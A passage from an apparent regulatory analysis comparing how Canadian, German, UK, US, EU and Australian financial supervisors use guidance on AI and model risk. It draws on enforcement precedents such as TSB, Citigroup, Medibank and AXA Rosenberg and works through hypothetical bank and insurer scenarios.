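Canada's banking and insurance supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), has chosen a similar instrument, but its Guideline E-23 covers models in general and explicitly includes AI and machine learning in its definition of a model. The guideline on model risk will apply from May 2027, five months before the first phase in Singapore. An earlier version covered only deposit-taking institutions, but the new one also covers federally regulated insurers. Under E-23, a firm should keep an inventory of its models, rate the risk of each, and review riskier ones more thoroughly.

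Like the MAS guidelines, E-23 is not itself law. OSFI can take a firm's model-risk management into account when it rates the firm, and it has separate legal powers to direct a bank to stop an unsafe practice. A Canadian bank that departs from E-23 must therefore persuade its supervisor that its own method controls the risk equally well, much as a Singapore bank must if it departs from the MAS guidelines.

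In Germany, the connection to binding law is much more direct. Section 25a of the Banking Act requires every bank to have a proper business organisation, including appropriate and effective risk management. The financial supervisor, BaFin, interprets this requirement in a circular, the Minimum Requirements for Risk Management (MaRisk). In 2023 it added a chapter on models, worded broadly enough to cover AI.

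MaRisk does not create new legal duties, and German courts do not have to accept BaFin's interpretation. But when a bank departs from the circular, BaFin can argue that the bank is breaching the Banking Act and order it to correct its organisation. External auditors also check each bank's risk management every year and report to BaFin, so a bank may have to defend an unusual approach to its auditor before it meets an examiner.

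Singapore leaves firms the most room to differ, though only slightly more than Canada. MAS treats observance as a matter of degree, lets firms work out how to meet its expectations, and accepts basic policies from firms that use little AI. Canada's E-23 is also flexible about method, but it is built around a more standard process of listing, rating and reviewing models. Germany leaves the least room because BaFin can treat a serious departure from its circular, MaRisk, as a breach of statute, although MaRisk allows smaller and simpler banks to do less.

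If a German bank cannot persuade BaFin and receives a formal order, it can challenge the order in court and argue, as bunq did in the Netherlands, that the law sets an aim and leaves the method to the bank. A Singapore firm with an unfavorable risk assessment has no comparable order to challenge unless MAS goes on to use its binding powers, so its freedom to depart from the guidelines depends mostly on whether its examiners find its reasons convincing.

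## The United Kingdom: customer outcomes and personal accountability

Weak controls over AI have consequences mainly for the firm in Germany and Singapore, but in the United Kingdom a named executive can also lose money and their career. British firms also have a duty that concerns what happens to their customers, so well-documented policies may not be enough.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is the UK's conduct supervisor, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, is its prudential supervisor. Neither plans to write rules specifically for AI, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Both say their existing frameworks cover AI.

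### What the Consumer Duty requires

Under the FCA's Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, a firm "must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". Three broad rules support the duty by requiring firms to act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and help customers pursue their financial objectives. The FCA also expects good outcomes in four areas, which A&O Shearman's *UK FCA clarifies expectations on the consumer duty* (2026) lists as the governance of products and services, price and value, customer understanding, and customer support.

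Under the Consumer Duty, the FCA judges a firm by what a prudent firm would do if it sold the same product to the same kind of customer, so the duty does not guarantee every customer a good outcome. The duty falls on the firm. Customers cannot sue over a breach, but they can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

None of these rules mentions AI, but a lender that uses AI to refuse loans or answer questions still has to deliver good outcomes. Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance* suggests that the duty could lead firms to tell customers how they use AI and to make sure the AI does not discriminate against vulnerable people. Under the FCA's 2022 guidance on the duty, a firm may not be acting in good faith if its algorithms amplify bias and produce systematically worse results for some groups, unless the firm can objectively justify the difference.

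What a supervisor can do about a chatbot's error depends on the duty it enforces. In the hypothetical American case of a chatbot that misstated a payment deadline, a US examiner could do little under the safety standard. In Britain, regardless of the bank's profits, the FCA could ask whether the bank should have foreseen that a chatbot might give wrong deadlines, and why it did not notice thousands of unexpected fees.

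Firms must also monitor what happens to their customers. In July 2026 the FCA published examples of good and poor monitoring, which Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA good and poor practice examples in relation to monitoring consumer outcomes* (2026) summarises. Small firms can track just a few indicators if they can show how they find and correct harm. A small lender with a chatbot might only need to check complaints and a sample of conversations each month.

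### When an executive has to answer for a failure

The Senior Managers regime began with banks in 2016 and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms. A firm must give the regulators a written statement of what each senior manager is responsible for, so if something goes wrong, the regulators can find out whose job it was to prevent it.

Under the regime's "duty of responsibility", a regulator can penalise a senior manager if it proves three things:

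1. The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
2. The manager was responsible at the time for the activity in which the breach happened.
3. The manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or stop it.

An earlier version of the law would have made managers prove that they had acted reasonably. Parliament dropped this requirement in 2016, though records would still help managers defend their conduct.

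Senior managers must also follow conduct rules. These require them to take reasonable steps to control their part of the business effectively and keep it compliant with regulatory requirements, and to delegate to suitable people and oversee them. A regulator can enforce these rules against a manager without bringing a case against the firm.

| | Consumer Duty | Duty of responsibility | Senior managers' conduct rules |
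|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears it? | The firm | The manager responsible for the activity | Each senior manager |
| What is the test? | Whether the firm acted to deliver good outcomes, as a prudent firm would | Whether the manager took reasonable steps to prevent or stop the firm's breach | Whether the manager took reasonable steps to control the business, keep it within the rules and oversee delegates |
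| What can guidance show? | That the firm could have foreseen a harm | That the manager could have known which steps to take | That the manager could have known what good control looks like |

The regime has no senior post for AI. At a large bank, one executive may run an AI system, another may be responsible for the loans it approves, and a third may oversee risk. If their statements of responsibilities do not make clear who can switch the system off, each may reasonably think it is someone else's job.

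The Bank of England's *FS2/23* (2023) reports that respondents to a 2022 discussion paper from the Bank and the FCA said firms' governance structures and the Senior Managers regime were sufficient to deal with AI risks. Many respondents were firms with an interest in avoiding new rules. AI agents have since made it harder to judge whether these arrangements are sufficient, because an executive may have to answer for a long series of actions that no employee chose individually.

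### A named executive for model risk

The PRA partly solved this problem for large banks in SS1/23, a nonbinding statement that took effect in May 2024. It applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate regulatory capital. Its five principles of model risk management cover how banks identify and classify models, govern them, develop and use them, validate them independently, and limit the damage when they are unreliable.

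These principles resemble the old American guidance, SR 11-7. But under SS1/23, each bank should also choose a senior manager to take overall responsibility for its model-risk framework. Once the bank writes that responsibility into the manager's statement, the manager's legal duty to take reasonable steps covers it. A nonbinding text can therefore determine who has a legal duty.

The statement defines models broadly and covers those that produce qualitative results. Unlike the American guidance of April 2026, it does not exclude generative AI. Respondents to the 2022 discussion paper thought the PRA's principles were sufficient for AI model risk but wanted some areas clarified or strengthened.

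### Parliament loses patience

The House of Commons Treasury Committee, a group of MPs who scrutinise the Treasury and the financial regulators, concluded that the authorities' wait-and-see approach exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. The committee questioned witnesses from the FCA and the Bank of England in October 2025 (*Oral evidence*) and published its conclusions in its *15th Report* on 20 January 2026.

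The committee asked the FCA to publish comprehensive and practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how the consumer-protection and personal-accountability rules apply to AI. It also wanted the regulators to run stress tests based on AI failures, and urged the Treasury to bring major AI and cloud suppliers under direct oversight. It did not ask for a new AI law. The committee cannot impose legal obligations, as HFW's *AI in financial services* points out, so its report was itself nonbinding.

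The Treasury, the FCA and the Bank of England replied in April, in the committee's *7th Special Report* (2026). All three rejected the phrase "wait and see". They said that existing frameworks applied to AI and that they would intervene in proportion to risk, according to Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026). The Treasury added that it supported safe adoption of AI, not adoption at any cost.

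The duties already applied, as the regulators said, but this did not resolve the committee's more practical complaint. Latham & Watkins reported in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) that firms had welcomed the FCA's promise not to write AI rules, then struggled to work out what the existing rules meant in untested situations.

Firms disagreed on the remedy. *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, by the industry body TheCityUK, reports that some members wanted nonbinding examples based on realistic scenarios. Others wanted any clarification to address only clearly defined problems backed by evidence. Their caution makes sense, because advice can come to be treated as a standard, as SR 11-7 was.

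In January, the FCA launched the Mills Review of AI in retail finance. The review's report made seven recommendations but left the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers regime unchanged, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*.

### The FCA's October 2026 examples

On 19 October 2026 the FCA published *AI in financial services: good practice and areas for improvement*. Its examples come from the FCA's supervision, discussions with industry and AI Lab, which includes a programme for testing AI in live use. They cover the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, meaning a firm's ability to keep important services running. The FCA also warned firms about "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, 2026).

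The FCA classifies its *AI in financial services* (2026) page as "Good and poor practice". The page creates no new rule, and ignoring one of its examples is not in itself a breach, although lawyers and journalists call it guidance.

The FCA's long-standing enforcement policy treats case studies of good and bad practice as supporting material. They do not bind firms, but in an investigation the FCA can use them to show that a firm could have predicted that its conduct would fall below the required standard. The FCA can also use them to argue that a breach was more serious, or to answer a firm that accuses it of judging past conduct by newer standards.

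Lawyers disagree about how much the October document adds. Latham & Watkins expects closer scrutiny and advises firms to compare each use of AI with the examples. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thinks the findings do little to clarify what the FCA expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). Both can be right, because an investigator can still draw many questions from a vague document.

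In November, the FCA followed the examples with a page on AI agents, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. But when a firm uses agents, the firm and its senior managers remain responsible for meeting its regulatory obligations, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026).

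### How the examples could be used against an executive

A hypothetical bank buys an AI system in January 2027 to find borrowers who need extra help because of illness or bereavement. The system reads customers' messages and refers 400 people a month to a specialist team, which can waive fees or delay payments. At the start of March the supplier updates the model, and referrals fall to 150 a month. Nobody at the bank notices until the end of August.

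If customers' needs did not change, the bank missed about 250 vulnerable people a month, or 1,500 over six months. The FCA would have a good case under the Consumer Duty, because a prudent bank would foresee that a software update could change who gets help and would monitor the number of referrals.

The case against the executive in charge of lending depends on what she did. Suppose she approved the system because the supplier promised 95% accuracy, and her monthly reports covered only its cost and speed. Using the three areas in the October examples, an investigator could ask whether anyone checked that vulnerable customers were getting help, who was supposed to tell her if they were not, and whether the bank could have returned to manual referrals while it investigated the update.

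Her reliance on the supplier would look particularly bad because the FCA had warned about such reliance less than three months before the launch. She would have had a duty to take reasonable steps even without the warning, but the warning makes it much harder for her to say that nobody could have expected her to check.

Now suppose she had tested the system on 500 old cases, ordered an alert for any fall in referrals of more than 20%, and put a qualified deputy in charge of it, but the deputy had switched off the alert in March and sent her false figures. The bank would still have failed the same 1,500 customers, but she would have a strong defence, because steps can be reasonable even if they fail. The investigator would have to show that she should have distrusted the deputy or looked at the raw figures herself.

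She cannot learn from a warning about overreliance whether 500 test cases were enough or whether the alert should have gone off at 10%. To judge those points, the FCA would need evidence about this system and about what competent managers do elsewhere. If the whole episode had happened in 2025, the FCA also could not use examples from October 2026 to prove what she should have known at the time.

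### TSB, its chief information officer and Citigroup

No published FCA or PRA enforcement case yet concerns an AI system. The best guides to what such a case might look like are precedents involving ordinary technology.

In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' data to a new computer platform, which Sabis, a sister company in the Sabadell banking group, had built and would run. The data moved successfully, but the platform immediately had problems. Customers could not use online banking or reach the bank by phone, and all branches were affected. TSB did not return to normal until December and paid customers £32.7 million in compensation. The regulators found that TSB had not planned and tested the move well enough or properly managed the risks of relying on Sabis.

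The PRA separately fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, in April 2023. Before the move, Abarca relied on a written assurance that Sabis was ready. Sabis depended on many suppliers, and some of them had only said that they expected to be ready. The PRA found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised the outsourcing adequately. An executive who accepts an AI developer's assurance about a model that runs on another company's cloud could make a similar mistake.

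The Citigroup case began on 2 May 2022, when a trader in London tried to sell $58 million of shares and accidentally created an order for $444 billion. The firm's controls blocked $255 billion of it, but the remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm that sold shares in small batches. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. A pop-up had listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible, and the trader could dismiss it without reading the rest.

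The pop-up is a good example of worthless human oversight, even though that algorithm was not AI. A person technically approved the order but had almost no chance of understanding what was wrong with it.

| Case | Fine | Main duties breached | Part played by guidance or internal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSB, December 2022 | £48.65 million (FCA £29.75 million, PRA £18.9 million) | Act with skill and care; organise and control the business and its outsourcing | TSB's plans and outsourcing policy helped show how it had managed the risks |
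| Carlos Abarca, April 2023 | £81,620 (PRA) | Take reasonable steps to keep his area within the rules | The binding outsourcing rules mattered most; TSB's own arrangements were evidence |
| Citigroup Global Markets, May 2024 | £61.6 million (FCA £27.8 million, PRA £33.9 million) | Act with skill and care; control risks; meet the rules on algorithmic trading | A nonbinding PRA statement from 2018 had already explained what it expected of trading algorithms |

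The legal basis for all three of these fines was binding rules, not guidance. The regulators could cite rules on outsourcing or algorithmic trading, which are much more specific than a general duty to keep good controls. A case about a chatbot would probably rely more on the Consumer Duty and on supporting material such as the October examples, so it could be harder to win.

Law firms expect such cases to follow the same pattern. Regulation Tomorrow's *AI regulation in financial services* (2025) predicts that the FCA will act when firms fail to meet existing obligations, for example by not understanding how a model makes decisions or not monitoring its results. WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) adds cases where firms use unsuitable data or outside models they cannot show they have tested. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* quotes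 lawyers who warn that enforcement could follow failings the FCA has detected at more than 200 firms. These are forecasts, and poor practice at a firm is not necessarily a breach of its obligations.

### Does personal liability make guidance bite harder?

A bank can treat a fine as a business expense, but FCA rules stop it from paying an employee's fine. A banned executive may never work in the industry again. Even without a ban, an executive needs approval for her next senior post, and her new employer must ask for references covering the past six years. She therefore has much more reason than the bank's shareholders to read the October examples and check whether her department resembles the bad ones.

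Regulators rarely punish senior managers, which weakens this argument. Abarca's fine came seven years after the regime began and was about one six-hundredth of TSB's. Some other well-known cases had little to do with how a manager ran a business. The regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower. In 2024 the FCA fined Kristo Käärmann, the head of the payments company Wise, £350,000 for not telling it about a problem with his personal taxes. An executive could reasonably conclude that personal misconduct puts her at greater risk than poor supervision of a model.

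A rule that deterred every manager from misconduct would lead to few fines, so the small number of fines does not prove that the regime has little effect. About 95% of the firms surveyed for the PRA's 2020 evaluation said the regime had a positive effect on individuals' behaviour. But those firms were answering their own supervisor, and the PRA did not compare them with similar firms outside the regime or ask whether managers followed guidance more closely.

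Personal liability probably makes executives take guidance more seriously, but its most reliable effect may be to change what they put on record. An executive's "reasonable steps" are judged years later, largely from emails, minutes and reports. Executives can protect themselves by having an AI system tested and fixing the problems found, or by asking for a memo recording that somebody considered the risk. The memo takes less work, but until the regulators publish an AI case, nobody knows how much protection it offers.

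## Insurance: unfair-discrimination law and governance duties

US insurance supervisors can base AI guidance on a more specific law than a manager's duty to take reasonable steps. State laws forbid insurers to discriminate unfairly between customers, whether a person or a machine makes the decision. Insurers routinely price by risk, and most charge a 19-year-old driver more than a 45-year-old because teenagers crash more often. Traditionally, an insurer discriminates unfairly when it charges two people different prices for the same risk.

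AI makes such discrimination harder to spot. A pricing model can use hundreds of facts about a customer's shopping or neighbourhood, and some of them may correlate closely with race even if the model has no data on race. Many states have addressed this through a nonbinding bulletin, while Colorado has passed a law.

### The commissioners' model bulletin

State commissioners supervise most insurance in the United States. They coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which drafts model laws and bulletins but cannot make law. In December 2023, the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on AI. Commissioners can fill in their state's own statutes and send it to every licensed insurer. By July 2024, 13 jurisdictions had adopted the bulletin with few or no changes (Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues, 2024, *NYDFS Adopts Circular Letter on the Use of AI in Insurance*).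 By late 2025, about half the states had done so.

The NAIC (2023) based the bulletin on five model laws, which states enact in their own versions. The examples in the last column are invented.

| State law on | What it does | How AI could cause a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair trade practices | Bans unfair or deceptive practices | A chatbot misdescribes what a policy covers |
| Claims settlement | Sets standards for investigating and deciding claims | A fraud score rejects claims that nobody investigates |
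| Property and casualty rates | Bans excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory rates | A model charges different prices for the same risk |
| Corporate governance disclosure | Makes insurers report how they govern themselves | The insurer misreports who oversees its AI |
| Market conduct | Lets the state investigate how insurers treat customers | The insurer withholds records about a model |

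Under the bulletin, every insurer should have a written programme for any AI that makes or supports regulated decisions. Senior managers should run it and answer to the board. The programme should cover each system from design to retirement, including systems bought from suppliers, and include procedures for telling customers when the insurer uses AI. The insurer decides how strict its controls need to be by considering factors such as how badly a wrong decision could hurt a customer and how much humans are involved in the decision.

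The programme is meant to prevent an "adverse consumer outcome", which the NAIC defines as a decision that harms a consumer and violates insurance standards. A lawful price rise does not count, even if it harms the consumer. This narrow definition keeps the bulletin close to existing law, so insurers would struggle to argue that a commissioner has invented a new duty.

The word "bias" has a weaker legal basis. AM Best's *NAIC Executive Committee Adopts AI Bulletin Leaving 'Bias' in Text* (2023) reported that the NAIC kept the word even though trade groups objected that it is not the legal standard. A model that consistently overestimates the cost of insuring red cars is statistically biased, but few people would call that a civil-rights problem. An examiner who found bias would still have to connect it to something the statutes forbid.

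The NAIC also lists what an examiner may request: the written programme, an inventory of models, the sources of their data, test results, and evidence that the insurer checks whether a model's performance has declined. If an outside company supplied the system, the examiner may ask for the contract and the insurer's background checks on the supplier. The power to demand these records comes from the state's examination laws, so an insurer without a written programme must still answer the examiner's requests.

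Insurers may use "alternative means" to show that they comply with the law, so an insurer could skip the written programme. In practice, it would still need records of how it tested its models, which make up much of what the programme would have produced.

### The examiners' tool and its pilot

Examiners who have never examined an AI system need more guidance than a list of documents. In summer 2025 an NAIC working group proposed the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, a set of questionnaires for examiners. States do not have to use it, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams* (2025). Examiners use the first questionnaire to find out how much AI a company uses, and can then choose from three others that cover governance, high-risk systems and data in more detail.

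Twelve states, including California, Colorado and Florida, began piloting the NAIC's AI Systems Evaluation Tool in March 2026. Lawson, Goodwin and colleagues expected the pilot to run until September (*NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States*). States used the tool in market conduct examinations, financial examinations and more general inquiries, according to an NAIC (2026) summary. The pilot focused mainly on possible harm to consumers, but regulators also asked whether AI could weaken an insurer's finances, Law Week Colorado reported in *Regulators probe AI oversight in insurance pilot*.

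At a February meeting of the working group, an NAIC (2026) official discussed wording to the effect that the tool's risk-assessment elements were not intended to create new requirements. The law firm Foley's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Request* was more cautious, advising insurers to treat a request as a "de facto early exam-style inquiry" that could influence what examiners look at later. A questionnaire can affect an examination without changing the law. An insurer that cannot say how many models it has, for example, will probably get a longer examination.

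The pilot has produced more information about procedure than about insurers. The NAIC's June 2026 materials describe how states were using the questionnaires but contain little about whether examiners using them found unfair prices or undisclosed systems. Surveys of participating companies were due to continue until 30 September, and the NAIC planned to release a revised version of the tool for comment that month, according to Coverager's *The NAIC Is Building an AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026).

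The pilot states coordinated their choice of companies, so the share of those companies with poor controls would not reliably estimate the share across the industry. The company surveys can show whether the questions were clear or expensive to answer, but to learn whether the tool improves supervision, the NAIC would have to compare what examiners found with it and without it.

### New York's letter and Colorado's law

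New York's Department of Financial Services issued its own guidance, Insurance Circular Letter 7, in July 2024. The letter covers only underwriting and pricing (whom an insurer accepts and what it charges), but in much more detail than the NAIC's bulletin. It applies to AI models even if they use no outside consumer data, as Debevoise notes in *NYDFS Adopts Final Circular on Use of AI or External Data* (2024).

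Before using an AI system or outside data, a New York insurer should check for unfair discrimination in three steps, which Alvarez and colleagues set out:

1. The insurer checks whether the system has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group, comparing customers in similar situations. If it finds no such effect, it can stop.
2. If it finds one, the insurer looks for a legitimate and lawful reason. If there is none, it has to change the system and start again.
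3. If there is a good reason, the insurer searches for a less discriminatory method that would still meet its business needs. If it finds one, it should switch and test the new method. If not, it should repeat the search at least once a year.

The department left insurers to judge how large a difference counts as disproportionate. This gives them flexibility but also makes it easier for an insurer to decide that its own model is acceptable. The law firm Hinshaw, in *NYSDFS Issues Final Circular for Insurers on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), wrote that the department issued the letter as guidance and that it "imposes significant obligations", so an insurer reading that advice could reasonably treat the letter as law.

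Colorado did pass a law. Its legislature approved the act in June 2021, and the governor signed it a month later, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021). The act covers outside information such as credit scores, shopping habits and court records, along with models that use it. Under the resulting section of the Colorado Revised Statutes, *Insurers' use of external consumer data and information sources* (2021), unfair discrimination includes using data or a model that meets all of these conditions:

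- The data or model correlates with race, sex, religion, disability or another protected characteristic.
- Its use produces a disproportionately negative outcome for that group.
- The negative outcome is greater than the "reasonable correlation" with losses, costs or other aspects of the insurance practice can explain.

This departs from how insurers have historically understood unfair discrimination, as ThinkAdvisor's *What Colorado's New Data Regulations Could Mean for Insurers, Agents* (2023) observed. An insurer could once defend a rating factor by showing that it predicted claims. In Colorado it may also have to show that the factor does not burden a protected group more than the difference in claims justifies.

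The act left the details to the insurance commissioner, whose first regulation covered life insurers from November 2023. The commissioner extended it to car and health insurers in October 2025. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) requires an insurer to keep an inventory of its outside data and models, have its board or a board committee oversee them, and document how it tests for discrimination. The regulation's testing framework covers only race, although the act protects several other characteristics.

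Each year an officer must sign a report of no more than ten pages attesting that the insurer complies. If the insurer cannot attest to this, it must submit a plan to correct the problem. The Division can fine an insurer that breaks the regulation, order it to stop, or suspend or revoke its licence.

### One pricing model under three sets of rules

A hypothetical car insurer buys a "lifestyle score" that a data company calculates from people's shopping, home ownership and location. The insurer's pricing model uses the score because it predicts claims well across all customers. The insurer has no data on race, so it must estimate race before it can test for discrimination.

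One method of estimating race, which New York mentions but does not endorse, is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It starts with the racial makeup of people with the customer's surname and adjusts this for where the customer lives. Suppose 60% of people with a customer's surname are Black, which gives odds of 1.5 to 1. If Black people with that surname are twice as likely as others with it to live in her district, the odds double to 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%. The method will often be wrong about individuals, but it can reveal a pattern across 100,000 customers.

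In this case, Black drivers pay an average of $1,380 a year, 15% more than the $1,200 paid by other drivers with the same car, mileage and driving record. Black drivers' claims cost the insurer only 5% more, which would account for $60 of the $180 difference.

In a state that has adopted the NAIC's bulletin, an examiner can demand the model's records and the contract with the data company. But the bulletin only encourages insurers to test for unfair discrimination, so the insurer may have no test results to hand over. The insurer will argue that the model's score predicts claims, which is the traditional defence. The examiner could ask for customer data and run the test, but a small insurance department may not have a statistician.

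In New York, the insurer should have run the test before it used the score. The 15% difference would take it to the second step, where it could cite the score's ability to predict claims. If it found in the third step that removing the shopping data cut the difference to 7% and made the model only slightly less accurate, it should switch to the model without that data.

If the insurer refused, New York's department would have to prove that the original prices broke the state's insurance law, because it could not punish the insurer just for ignoring the letter. The insurer's own records would be useful evidence, since they would show that the insurer knew about a fairer model and chose not to use it.

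In Colorado, the score seems to meet the statutory definition of unfair discrimination because it correlates with race, Black drivers pay more, and $120 of the difference has no basis in claims. An officer who knew this could not honestly attest that the insurer was dealing with discrimination properly.

Colorado's regulation requires insurers to remedy discrimination they detect through quantitative tests "established by the Division". The Division proposed a testing regulation for life insurers in September 2023 and was still working on it in July 2024. In September 2025, Debevoise's *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025) still advised insurers to watch for guidance on testing. Until the Division sets a test for car insurance, the insurer has a binding duty to organise itself for testing but no official test to pass or fail.

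| Can the supervisor compel the insurer to: | State using the NAIC bulletin | New York | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over records about the score? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keep a written governance framework for the model? | No, but it should | No, but it should | Yes |
| Test the prices for racial differences? | No, only encouraged | No, but it should before using the score | Yes, once the Division sets the test |
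| Look for a less discriminatory model? | No | No, but it should | Not expressly, but it must remedy unfair discrimination |
| Have an officer sign an annual report? | No | No | Yes |
| Change the prices? | If they break state insurance law | If they break state insurance law | If they break state insurance law |

The states also differ in how they protect the records. In Colorado, documents that insurers submit under the act are confidential, and customers cannot use them as evidence in private lawsuits. New York promises confidentiality only where its freedom-of-information law allows an exception. A New York insurer therefore has more reason to worry about who might read an unfavourable test result, and a cautious lawyer might advise it to test less thoroughly.

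### The European opinion

Europe's insurance authority, EIOPA, published an opinion on AI governance in August 2025. It is even less like a rule for insurers than the NAIC's bulletin, because EIOPA (2025) addressed it to national supervisors and stated that it sets no new requirements. Unlike the banking guidelines that French banks challenged in court, an opinion does not require supervisors to comply or explain why they don't. EIOPA's opinion still matters to insurers because it sets out, for their supervisors, how EIOPA interprets insurers' binding duties.

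Most of those duties come from two EU laws. Solvency II requires insurers to have an effective system of governance, and the Insurance Distribution Directive requires them to treat customers fairly when selling insurance. EIOPA interprets these laws as including expectations about data quality, record-keeping, explanations, human oversight and cybersecurity.

An insurer should first assess each AI system's possible impact, then choose controls to match. The law firm William Fry lists EIOPA's criteria in *Integrating AI Systems*, including how many customers the system affects, how independently it acts, and whether the insurance is compulsory. The hypothetical car insurer's model would score high on several criteria. It affects every customer, and drivers in the EU must have liability insurance, so they cannot avoid unfair prices by going without. A tool that summarises internal meetings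 would need very few controls. According to DLA Piper (2025), EIOPA clarified after consulting the industry that supervisors should expect only limited measures for low-risk systems.

The opinion does not cover AI systems that the EU's AI Act classifies as high-risk, including those that assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance. The Act's requirements for those systems have not yet taken effect, so supervisors have a detailed interpretation for car-insurance pricing but only the general duties for life insurance, where the EU considers the danger greater.

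The split could also cause confusion later. The trade body Insurance Europe warned that some countries may choose their data-protection authority to enforce the AI Act in insurance. A company that sells both life and car insurance could then answer to different authorities for two very similar models.

Other insurance supervisors have taken the same approach. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors, which sets global standards, published a paper in July 2025 explaining how its existing principles apply to AI, without creating new standards. Bermuda's supervisor proposed an outcomes-based framework that year, and Malaysia's central bank consulted on responsible use of AI in finance (Andres, 2025, *Weekly Newsletter*).

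### A capital charge instead of a fine

Supervisors can impose capital charges on insurers too, as MAS did on the bank DBS. In October 2022 criminals stole the records of 9.7 million current and former customers of Medibank, Australia's largest health insurer. They published the data after Medibank refused to pay a ransom, according to Lander & Rogers' *Case study*.

Australia's prudential supervisor, APRA (2023), reviewed the attack on Medibank and raised the insurer's capital requirement by A$250 million from July 2023. By then Medibank had fixed the specific weaknesses that let the attackers in, but APRA wanted wider security improvements. The increase was to stay until Medibank completed an agreed programme of work to APRA's satisfaction. Unlike a one-off fine, it gave Medibank a reason to finish the work quickly.

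Medibank could bear the cost. It said it already had enough capital to meet the new requirement and would still have A$148 million unallocated. If the company earned 4% on the A$250 million and its shareholders expected 10%, holding the money would cost them about A$15 million a year. Medibank's shares fell by as much as 4.6% that day on the news, Rappler reported.

Like the DBS case, the Medibank case is a limited precedent for AI guidelines, because it followed actual harm to customers and enforced binding security requirements. The prudential standard CPS 234 requires Australian insurers to protect their information in proportion to the threats they face. APRA's announcement referred to companies' "obligations in relation to cyber risk" without naming the standard. In a separate lawsuit, shareholders alleged that Medibank had failed to comply with CPS 234 over three years, according to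 Clyde & Co's *A new fight?* (2023).

An earlier Australian case is a better comparison for poor AI governance. In 2019 APRA added A$250 million to the capital requirement of the insurer Allianz Australia because of weaknesses in its risk governance. Allianz had described these weaknesses in a self-assessment that APRA requested after an inquiry into a bank. APRA cut the add-on to A$150 million in December 2020 and removed it in July 2022 (APRA, 2022). A supervisor with a binding risk-management duty to rely on could treat an insurer that had lost track of its AI models the same way. The case also shows that candour can be risky for insurers, since Allianz's own report led to the add-on.

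Neither Australian case concerned AI or relied on AI guidance. In the United States, enforcement that did rely on such guidance could be hard to recognise. A commissioner who punished the hypothetical car insurer would cite the state's ban on unfairly discriminatory rates, even if the examiner had found the problem by following the NAIC's bulletin. The examination report might show more of the guidance's role than the final order. Many states publish their reports on insurers' market conduct, while bank examination findings stay confidential, so the public may learn how examiners use AI guidance sooner in insurance than in banking.

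## Securities: duties to supervise, take care and tell the truth

Securities enforcement leaves a fuller public record than banking or insurance, because the main US regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), publishes its orders and names the duty each firm breached. The SEC oversees investment advisers, brokers and companies that sell securities to the public. It has no rule on how to test an investment model, yet advisers have paid hundreds of millions of dollars in repayments and penalties over faulty models. Those cases rested on general duties, as did Australian court rulings on weak cybersecurity, and supervisors' guidelines played very little part in either country.

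### Three models that nobody controlled properly

A US investment adviser has a fiduciary duty to act in its clients' best interests and tell them all material facts. The SEC's compliance rule also requires it to adopt and follow written procedures "reasonably designed" to prevent breaches of the law governing advisers, though neither the rule nor the fiduciary duty mentions software.

AXA Rosenberg managed money with a computer model that chose shares largely without human involvement. One component estimated risks, such as holding too many shares in one industry, and another used those estimates to build each client's portfolio. In April 2007 the firm introduced a new risk component. Two programmers connected it to the rest of the model, and nobody independently checked their code.

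Some risk estimates reached the portfolio builder as decimals and others as percentages, and the code did not convert them to the same scale. If a 5% estimate arrived as 0.05, for example, the program would treat it as a hundredth of its true size. The error effectively disabled one of the model's main risk controls, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011).

An employee discovered the error in June 2009. A senior official told staff to keep quiet about it and delay fixing it. When clients complained about their returns, the firm blamed market volatility. The firm told the SEC only in March 2010, after examiners had announced a visit. It repaid clients $217 million, the estimated loss across 608 portfolios, and paid a $25 million penalty. The SEC (2011) later charged the firm's co-founder, Barr Rosenberg, with fraud for concealing the error.

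The cover-up made fraud easy to allege, but the SEC also charged the company that built the model with breaching the compliance rule, because its procedures did not address the risk of coding errors. The SEC treats inadequate procedures as a violation in their own right, so the firm could have faced this charge even if it had disclosed the error immediately. Staff had also ignored the firm's policy of telling senior management about any control failure that cost at least $25,000.

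Aegon's American fund business, much of which uses the Transamerica name, assigned a recent MBA graduate who had never managed a portfolio to build its models. In late 2011, internal auditors warned that the business had no formal controls to make sure the models worked. An employee in the risk department wrote that the company was putting "the cart before the horse" by planning to launch a fund before validating its model. The company launched the fund anyway, and within days a quick review found that the fund's allocations to different investments did not add up to 100%.

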